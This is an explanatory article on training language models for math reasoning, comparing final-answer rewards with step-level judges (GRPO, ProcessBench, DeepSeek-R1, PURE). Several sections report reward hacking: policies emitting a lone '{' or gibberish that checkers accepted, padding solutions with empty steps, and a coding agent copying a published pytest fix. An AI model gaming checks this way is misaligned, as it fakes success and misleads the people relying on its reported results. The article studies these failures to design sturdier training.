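# Training a language model with a step-level judge, compared with rewarding only the final answer

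## How reinforcement learning on final answers works, and what a step judge adds

Large language models usually write out their working on a mathematics problem before answering. Developers improve this skill with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, the attempts are scored, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest scoring method is based only on the final answer. A more elaborate method uses a second model to judge each step of the working.

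The model being trained is the policy, and each complete solution it writes is a rollout. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the whole reward comes from an answer check, a fixed program that compares the final answer with a known correct one and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularized it. A step judge is a learned model that grades the intermediate steps, so it can provide information that a single 1 or 0 leaves out. But the judge makes mistakes, which may cause problems when a policy trains against it for a long time.

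### From marks to advantages

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop stage by stage. In each round, the policy writes several rollouts for each problem in a batch, the answer check grades them, and the training program uses the grades to adjust the policy's weights. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch of rollouts. Ordinary fine-tuning can reuse the same worked examples, but here the policy has to keep writing new solutions because every update changes it. In earlier measurements collected by Gholipour and colleagues, writing rollouts took between 70% and more than 90% of the time of a training step. In their own measurements, on shorter responses, it took 49% to 58%.

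Most of the work on step judges builds on one method for turning marks into adjustments, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method before it, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same problem. If r is a rollout's reward, its advantage is

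A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four solutions and the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. Each token (a word or a fragment of one) is assigned the advantage of the whole solution. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, a clipping rule limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty term pulls the policy back towards a reference copy of itself.

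When rewards are only 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a correct rollout gets √(wrong/right) and a wrong rollout gets −√(right/wrong), where "wrong" and "right" count the rollouts of each kind in the group. A correct rollout therefore has a stronger effect on the policy when successes are rare. In a group of sixteen with eight correct, each correct rollout gets 1. If only one of the sixteen is correct, it gets √15, about 3.87, and each of the fifteen wrong rollouts gets about −0.26.

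That effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a bias with some merit. A 2025 proposal removes the division, but this gives less weight to hard questions that the policy has only just begun to solve, which may be the most useful ones to learn from.

### Equal credit for a guess and a derivation

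The formula does not take into account how a solution reached its answer. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAPO* that a lucky guess and a rigorous derivation receive the same advantage if both end on the right number. Similarly, if a ten-step solution has nine sound steps but ends on a wrong number because of one arithmetic slip, the update makes all ten steps less likely alike.

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a solution are responsible for its result. Outcome-only training solves this imperfectly, by averaging. A sound step appears more often in rollouts that reach a correct answer, so its average advantage is positive over enough rollouts. But this takes many rollouts, and it doesn't correct bad habits that rarely make the answer wrong.

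Such habits are common, at least in the models that researchers have checked by hand. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians read solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of those solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 18.8% on the harder competition problems of MATH. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024, so the exact figures will be out of date. But for all of those models, correct answers came with faulty working more often on harder problems.

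Wang and colleagues sorted the roughly 7,400 training problems of MATH by the form of their answers and found that 55.95% have answers from a limited set, such as small integers or simple fractions. That figure overstates the risk of rewarding guesses, because for most of those problems a random guess from the set would be right 1% of the time or less. The risk is greatest for the roughly one quarter of all problems whose answer is an integer between −10 and 10, where a random guess is right 4.76% of the time. On these problems, a policy that only guessed would get at least one correct answer in about 54% of groups of sixteen rollouts, and a single correct rollout in a group would earn an advantage of 3.87.

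Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a modified advantage that gives every correct rollout the same weight however rare it is. The model averaged 36.61 over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24 with GRPO. However, it scored lower on MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems (53.6 against 56.6), and an existing variant of GRPO called DAPO reached nearly the same average, 36.27. These results are weak evidence that over-weighted guesses do much harm. The modification also still gives equal credit to a guess and a derivation in the same group, because distinguishing them requires reading the working.

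### Groups with identical rewards

If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. The penalty term still applies. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, warn that on such groups only the penalty changes the policy, and that it can make the policy drift or even unlearn.

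How often this happens depends on the chance p that the policy solves the problem and on the number G of rollouts in the group. If the rollouts are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group carries no signal with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the policy solves a problem nine times in ten, the probability that eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong is 0.9^8 + 0.1^8, or about 43%. The probability is the same if it solves the problem one time in ten.

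| Chance of solving the problem | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups help, and DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question. But each added rollout takes as much compute as the last, and even 64 are often not enough for problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

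When Tan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of groups without signal rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved and more groups became uniformly correct. Accuracy levelled off over the same period. Agrawal and colleagues measured the opposite case, where every rollout fails. Before training, this happened with the instruction-tuned version of the same model on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of problems in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO through the data only lowered those figures to 39.3% and 77.5%.

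Agrawal and colleagues regard groups of uniformly correct answers as mostly harmless, because the policy can already solve those problems, but Tan and colleagues blame these groups for the plateau. Which extreme matters more, all correct or all wrong, depends largely on whether the goal is more right answers or better reasoning behind the answers that are already right.

Changing GRPO's baseline or normalisation does not solve the problem. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reviews variants that do this and observes that any baseline computed from the group gives zero advantage when all the group's rewards are equal. DAPO discards these groups and samples new problems until the batch is full, which takes more and more sampling as the policy improves and more problems become easy. Other methods try to predict which problems will be useless and skip them. One of these, GRESO, made rollout generation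 2.4 times faster with no loss of quality, according to Gholipour and colleagues.

Skipping a group saves money but loses whatever its solutions contained. Eight failed attempts at an olympiad problem rarely fail in the same way. One may go wrong in its first line and another in its last. *TRCA* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, makes this point about groups in which every rollout fails. The final results cannot rank the rollouts, but their steps still differ, so scores for the steps can serve as the training signal instead.

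### What a step judge is

Researchers call a step judge a process reward model, or PRM, especially when its scores serve as rewards. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, distinguish two kinds of judge. A classifier judge takes in the problem and the solution so far and returns a score or a label for the latest step. Some classifiers replace the last layer of a language model with a small scoring layer, and others have the model output a single symbol such as + or −. Xiong and colleagues count both as classifiers because neither gives reasons. A generative judge writes out its reasoning about the step before giving a verdict. Either kind can learn from human labels, or from labels that a program makes by finishing the solution many times from a given step and counting the successes.

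An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how a generative judge's written reasoning lets people check its verdict. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets the wrong answer, 28. The judge, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the identity on 30°. Since cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, the identity fails, and the judge named that step as the first error. A classifier might well have given the step a low score too, but without an explanation to check.

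Step scores fit easily into GRPO, and *DeepSeekMath* already included a version that uses them. It standardises all the step scores in a group together, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores from its own step to the end of the solution. Suppose the judge scores the steps of one three-step solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and those of another 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. After standardisation, each 0.9 becomes +0.45 and the 0.1 becomes −2.24. Summing from each step onwards gives +1.34, +0.89 and +0.45 for the clean solution, and −1.34, −1.79 and −2.24 for the flawed one. The bad step gets the largest penalty, but the two sound steps before it also get large penalties, so credit assignment depends on how the step scores are combined as well as on the scores themselves.

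### How ProcessBench scores a judge

Researchers usually test step judges on ProcessBench, a benchmark built by Zheng and colleagues. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from the four sets named above. For each solution, the judge must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. The test stops at the first error because "correct" is hard to define for later steps, which may apply valid algebra to a wrong number.

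The reference labels come from people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three of them read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the benchmark probably lacks some of the most debatable cases, and a judge will also have to assess such cases during training.

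The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions without errors and one on flawed solutions, where the judge must identify the exact step that contains the error. A judge that approves everything gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its score is 0. A judge with accuracies of 90% and 60% scores 72, slightly below the plain average of 75.

In the first round of results, in late 2024, general language models prompted to criticise the solution beat most of the purpose-built classifiers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, while the classifier Math-Shepherd scored 31.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the models also differed in size and training. Written reasoning alone does not make a small model a good judge. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model,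 it scored 19.9. After they turned the same model into a classifier by training it on human step labels, it scored 56.5.

### Five ways into training

A verdict on a step has no effect on the policy until it enters the training somewhere, and researchers have tried several places.

- The judge can choose training examples, so that the policy learns from solutions whose steps the judge rated highly.
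- Its scores can serve as the reward, in place of the answer check or mixed with it.
- Its verdicts can change the advantage of particular steps, while the answer check still decides whether the solution as a whole counts as a success.
- It can act only where the answer check gives no signal, for instance in groups where every rollout failed.
- The policy can receive the judge's criticism as text and use it to write a better solution.

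Methods that use a step judge differ in how much influence they give it. If the judge's scores are the whole reward, any error in them is an error in the training objective. If the judge only selects examples from a fixed pool, the policy has far less opportunity to learn to exploit its errors.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that the policy's reward rises while the quality that the reward was meant to measure stalls or falls. This can happen without any intent by the policy, because training strengthens whatever earns reward, including any odd pattern of text that earns it without good reasoning.

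*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to exploit its answer checker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based answer check and used a small generative model to recheck any answer the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, average accuracy reached 57.3, against 55.0 for the rules alone. Fine-tuning the second checker raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but training with it went worse, and the best accuracy was 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while scores from GPT-4o, used as an independent reference, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce outputs such as a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct.

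A fixed answer check also makes mistakes, but mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that when rule-based checks accept an answer, they are right more than 99% of the time, but they reject about 14% of correct answers, usually over formatting. These mistakes are safer because a false rejection loses some training signal, while a false acceptance rewards the policy for bad work that it can then repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that checks that match answers mostly err by rejecting, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting. On MATH-500, one study in the review measured 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for a rule-based check, compared with 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances for a language-model judge.

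Their main conclusion is that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can trigger the error at will. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit a consistent one if it happens to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

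A learned judge is exposed to many more possible triggers of this kind than an answer check. The answer check extracts one short string and compares it with a known answer, so most of what the policy writes cannot affect the result. A step judge takes in all of the policy's working, so any part of it could affect the score. Fixed programs can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels, and trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. But a person can read a fixed program and fix the flaw, which nobody can do with a judge's weights.

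Generative judges may be more vulnerable to manipulation than classifiers. When Huang and colleagues attacked a range of checkers with empty symbols, gibberish and flattering prefixes, the generative ones were much easier to fool. The researchers suggest that the judge's written reasoning is part of the weakness, because a misleading phrase in the solution can steer that reasoning before the judge gives its verdict. When they used a classifier in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout.

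That classifier, however, had the correct final answer to compare with. A step judge often has no reference for the step it is judging, and judges have been less reliable without one. Gupta and Joshi report a study that trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

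## The case for rewarding only the answer: DeepSeek-R1 and the comparisons before it

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues first compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), before GRPO existed. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Human readers measured the trace error on 200 problems per model.

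### Right answers with faulty working

The most outcome-based policy began as the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated both steps. This method, called expert iteration, discards wrong solutions, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. The most process-based policy learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K.

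Uesato and colleagues also trained two judges. One learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. The other learned only from final answers. Every step in a solution counted as correct if the final answer was correct, and as incorrect otherwise. The judges could pick out good solutions during training and help choose among 96 attempts at test time.

| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
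|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, from five examples | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome-only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome-only, from five examples | Answer-label judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome-only | Answer-label judge | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then answer-label judge | Answer-label judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
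| Imitation, then step-label judge | Step-label judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

People usually cite the study for the result in the first two rows. Outcome-only training nearly matched imitation on final answers, using a few tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds, but its trace error was much higher.

The two measures differed because trace error counts only solutions with right answers, which would have earned full reward. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly computed six masks a day, then wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied by two days and got the right answer, 12. Outcome-only training would reinforce the mistaken sentence along with the arithmetic.

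The gap is less certain than it looks, though. The trace errors were 7.9% and 4.8% if both readers had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one reader's objection was enough. The policies also had different starting points. When the policy had first imitated human solutions, outcome-only training changed the trace error only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. With a judge choosing among its attempts, the same policy reached 3.7%, almost the same as the policy trained on step labels. Much of the bad working therefore probably came from never having learned good working, rather than from the answer reward itself.

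Step labels showed no clear advantage as a training signal in the experiment either. With one attempt per problem, the model's final-answer error was 35.0% after outcome-only training, 34.4% after training with the step-label judge and 31.2% after training with the answer-label judge. The answer-label judge had in effect learned to judge steps. It agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where a bad step is less likely to lead to a wrong result.

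*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) strengthened the case for step labels. Judges trained on step labels were clearly better at picking the best of 500 solutions than judges trained on outcomes. But the researchers tested the judges on reranking finished solutions and did not use them to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

### What DeepSeek trained

DeepSeek then showed how much a model could learn from answer rewards without a step judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in a longer journal version, describes two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. For each update, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A program checked mathematical answers and ran code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, depended only on whether the reasoning was inside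 the required tags.

Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The solutions grew much longer and began to include checks, revisions and alternative approaches, although the training gave no reward for any of these.

The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. After further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored 79.8% on AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500. These scores are good evidence that a policy doesn't need a step judge to reach high accuracy. They don't measure how often the steps behind the right answers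 were sound, which is where outcome-only training had looked weak in 2022.

Model size also mattered. The team's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. An answer reward can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, and the larger models presumably produced more of them.

### DeepSeek's reasons, tested

The DeepSeek researchers tried a process reward model and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. They gave four reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of a step is hard to label, the policy ends up hacking the judge, and retraining the judge takes compute and complicates the training. They granted that such a model is good at reranking solutions and guiding a search, but found its advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning limited compared with the extra compute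 it required. They also wrote that their failures do not show that the approach can't work. Their account includes no measurements, so readers can't tell how good the judge was or how quickly the policy exploited it.

The boundary between steps is mostly a matter of convention. Uesato and colleagues used line breaks in their 2022 study, and in agent tasks each action is a natural unit. It is harder to define a good step when a solution involves exploration. Their annotators had to mark any step that the solution would need to undo to reach the answer, and everything after that step counted as incorrect. That works for a short school problem. But R1-Zero often started down one path, wrote "wait" and began again, and the same rule would count its recovery as incorrect even if it succeeded. Better judges will not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide whether to reward steps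 for being true, for being useful, or for leading towards an answer. A designer can make that choice for a given task.

**Labelling a step.** DeepSeek objected that people are too slow to label steps at scale and that automatic labels may not be good enough. This objection had more to do with the judges of the time. The ProcessBench results of late 2024 support it for classifiers such as Math-Shepherd, but reasoning models already did far better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the need for step labels. Its judge writes out its reasoning, then predicts whether a solution's answer is right, and is rewarded only for that prediction. Checking the steps helps the judge predict correctly, so training improves the checking. This should work best where faulty steps lead to wrong answers, and less well on olympiad problems, where right answers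 often come with faulty steps.

Some steps can be checked without a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against a declared specification of the inputs and outputs allowed for that kind of operation. It argues, much as DeepSeek does, that learned step judges are opaque and open to gaming, and so bring back at the step level the problems that answer checks had removed. But such specifications are only available when the reasoning consists of well-defined operations, and ordinary mathematical prose does not.

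**Hacking the judge.** DeepSeek wrote that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". There is a principle behind this, since every learned judge makes some mistakes and training rewards the policy for finding them. How soon it finds them is another matter, and it depends on the judge and on the length of the training. DeepSeek itself used a learned reward model for helpfulness in the last stage of R1's training, where no answer check was possible. It confined the preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 updates because longer use risked hacking. So the team's own practice was to limit the policy's exposure to a learned judge, which is a weaker position than avoiding one. (Later experiments with classifier judges as the reward did produce hacking, some of it quickly.)

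The DeepSeek researchers also considered a language model safe to use as a grader if it could compare a short answer with a known correct one. But one policy learned to pass such a grader by outputting only "{", so the safety of this method also depends on the grader.

**Computing power.** This is the most dated of the four reasons, at least for running a judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with language models grading the answers against written criteria. One grader, Gemma 4 26B, took about half a second on a single H100 processor to grade a medical answer, or roughly 14 processor-hours for 96,000 answers. Averaged over the tests, policies trained with it scored within one percentage point of those trained with the best grader. Very weak graders harmed the policy, and so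 did a reasonably accurate 8-billion-parameter model when the policy it graded had started as a copy of it. These graders judged whole answers, and a judge that reasons about every step of a long solution will need more computing power. Retraining the judge as the policy changes adds still more. Uesato and colleagues had found in preliminary runs that retraining made no significant difference for policies that started from human solutions, but their training lasted only five rounds.

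DeepSeek also concluded that the overall benefit was too small. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) partly tests this conclusion by comparing four methods that reward intermediate steps with a GRPO baseline at two model sizes. Step rewards did better than the baseline in all eight comparisons on image-and-text tasks and in seven of eight on language tasks, but results on video were close to the baseline. Two of the four methods get their step rewards from fixed rules or from the success rate of sampled continuations, so this is not purely a test of learned judges. The paper's own method, which changes the prompt and not the reward, beat all four. Step rewards seem to help somewhat, but a developer with limited time could reasonably work on something else first.

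### What developers reported in 2026

Outcome rewards remained the norm. Plesner and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and cite 2026 reports from Microsoft, DeepSeek and the Kimi team in support. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason much like DeepSeek's for using them. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data can be checked by a program, so the developers did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 describes a framework built for steady gains over many thousands of training steps. The model page, *MAI Thinking 1*, lists verifiable reasoning, software engineering and tool use among the training tasks. Runs of that length would give a policy far more opportunity to exploit a judge's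 weaknesses than the 400 updates DeepSeek allowed.

The most detailed of these accounts, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a return to learned judges in a different role. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, whose score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Software tests supply the basic reward for coding tasks. Many solutions pass the same tests, so a grading agent compares solutions within a group to distinguish the better ones. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost.

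This grader evaluates the agent's behavior as well as its output, but its judgments contribute to a single advantage for each solution. It can therefore distinguish between two successful attempts, which a plain answer check can't do, and it doesn't have to assign credit to individual steps. For open-ended office tasks, a language model also marks individual items on a checklist.

In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, however, the agent has to trigger one particular bug in a program. The team rejected language-model judges for these tasks because they gave different verdicts on the same submission from one run to the next. Instead, a fixed program compares the type and location of the crash with a reference report.

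The coding tasks also complicate DeepSeek's worry that a policy would exploit a learned judge, because here a learned grader helps stop the policy from exploiting a fixed test. Asked to repair a bug in the testing tool pytest, one agent installed a newer release of pytest and read the published fix. A patch copied that way can pass every test. Xiaomi cut off network access, removed leaked solutions and had a dedicated agent search for remaining loopholes until it found none. During training, the grader also gives confirmed cheating zero reward.

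On this evidence, developers still rely mainly on checking the final answer where they can, and use learned judges mostly on whole solutions. But the evidence covers only a few companies, and the ones that publish least may do something else.

### Step rewards and faithful reasoning

The 2022 results suggested that the main benefit of step feedback would be sounder reasoning behind right answers, rather than higher accuracy. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that require a model to combine facts from several documents. Here, a step is "faithful" if it rests on the evidence needed for the answer. Whether the written reasoning shows how the model actually arrived at its answer is a separate question.

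Some of the questions could not be answered because a necessary document was missing, and the right response was to decline. The outcome reward depends on the share of questions the model answered correctly before training, x, and the share it answered wrongly, y. A correct response gets a reward of y, a needless refusal gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −x. On the MuSiQue benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially answered 59.2% of questions correctly and 16.3% wrongly. With those rates, guessing at an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess has more than a 78% chance of being right.

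A verifier then checks each step against the annotated evidence, and the result determines which steps the update affects. In the best-performing setting, the update reinforces only the supported steps of a solution with a positive advantage and penalises only the unsupported steps of a solution with a negative advantage.

During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. The rise mainly shows that the training worked as intended, because the method rewards almost exactly what this figure measures. A test on GSM8K, which the policy had not trained on, is more informative. A language model compared each sentence with reference solutions and rated 68.3% of the steps in correct solutions as faithful, versus 52.3% after GRPO.

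The effect on answers came from two changes at once, and Gui and colleagues separated them for the Qwen model, averaging over three benchmarks:

| Training | Correct | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new outcome reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with the step check | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the outcome reward, which penalized guessing. The step check alone lowered correctness by five points. Adding it to the new outcome reward recovered most of the lost correctness and removed a few more wrong answers. With a Llama model of similar size, the full method got 84.3% correct and 9.8% wrong, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% for GRPO, but took 13.7% more processor time.

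FaithRL avoids DeepSeek's labelling problem because its datasets list the evidence for every question. The verifier only checks whether a step uses that evidence, which is much easier than judging an unfamiliar line of mathematics. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the value of good step verdicts than about whether a judge can supply them without listed evidence.

Studies disagree on whether answer rewards make reasoning worse or merely fail to improve it. In *GRACE* (2026), which trained Qwen3 models to reason over supplied text, rewarding only task performance raised the smallest model's task score but lowered its faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6. Faithfulness fell similarly when a second judge, from a different model family, scored it. Adding a step judge trained on faithfulness labels improved both measures. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), whose method is also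 called FaithRL, also found that GRPO made unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers more common. Both declines occurred in small models (1.7 billion parameters in GRACE). In the 7-billion-parameter model that Gui and colleagues trained, however, faithfulness stayed roughly the same under GRPO.

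## Classifier judges as the reward: PURE and a 2026 stress test

A few months before DeepSeek reported its unsuccessful attempt with a process reward model, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) described one such failure in detail in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with an answer check on every problem and added a classifier judge's score for each step to the reward. With the answer check alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, it was down to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The judge gave high scores to steps that were true but useless, so the policy got more reward by writing more of them, until some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. Gao and colleagues then put bounds on the scores. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold from each score and turns any positive result into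 zero, so a good step adds nothing to the reward and a bad step lowers it. Their Delta rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The sum of these differences from any step onwards equals that step's own score, so extra steps add nothing. With both rules, training no longer collapsed and accuracy reached 31.4%, but the benefit over the answer check alone was small. Over six models, the bounded scores changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the answer check alone, or by +0.4 to +1.8 points when the models sampled their solutions at random.

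### From the sum to the minimum

In that experiment, the answer check still covered every problem. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) wanted to remove this check from most or all problems, which leaves much less to stop a policy from exploiting the judge's scores. They attributed reward hacking mainly to the rule that reinforcement learning uses to credit a step for what comes after it, and their method, PURE, replaces that rule.

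The usual value of step t is the expected sum of its own reward and all later rewards:

Q(t) = E[r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …]

Here γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The rule works better for a game in which points accumulate than for a calculation, where one wrong step can spoil the result however many good steps surround it. Researchers who use step judges to pick the best of several finished solutions already allow for this, typically by giving each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

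PURE applies the same idea to training. If step w has the lowest score in an n-step solution, the return of step t is

G(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps up to the worst one receive its score, because they led to it. Later steps receive nothing, because they cannot change the minimum.

Suppose a judge scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Without discounting, the scores sum to 1.9. If the policy appends two empty steps and the judge gives each of them 0.9, the sum rises to 3.7, and the wrong step's own return rises from 0.1 to 1.9. The minimum score stays at 0.1. When returns are based on the minimum, each of the three original steps has a return of 0.1 with or without the padding, and the empty steps get 0.

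In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation, so that existing training code can go on adding up rewards. It multiplies each score by a weight:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues chose, the weighted scores in the example add up to 0.1005 before the padding and 0.1011 after. The total also stays within the range of a single score, whereas an ordinary sum can grow as the solution gets longer.

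Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a rollout from their own training. The first three of its nine steps only planned the solution, and the other six carried it out, with mistakes. Their judge can give negative scores to wrong steps. Under the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six solution steps had negative returns. Training on those returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Under PURE's rule, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, −0.32.

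The minimum also has a weakness. Each additional step risks a low score, so a policy can raise the minimum by stopping before the difficult part. The table applies several rules to the same example, with a Clip threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | Steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Two empty steps added | Wrong step left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Sum after Clip | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
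| Sum after Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When PURE uses only the judge's scores as its reward, nothing discourages the model from stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answer check did, because an unfinished solution has no correct answer.

### What PURE gained

Cheng and colleagues built their judge by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a classifier on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The judge scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point more than the best earlier classifier. They then trained three policies on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They trained each policy once with only the answer check, once with only the judge, and once with the judge on every problem and the answer check on a random tenth. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

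| Policy | Before training | Answer check only | Judge only | Judge, with answer check on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The judge alone did about as well as the answer check, and combining the two worked best for all three policies. The best run averaged 53.3% and scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of problems from an American school competition.

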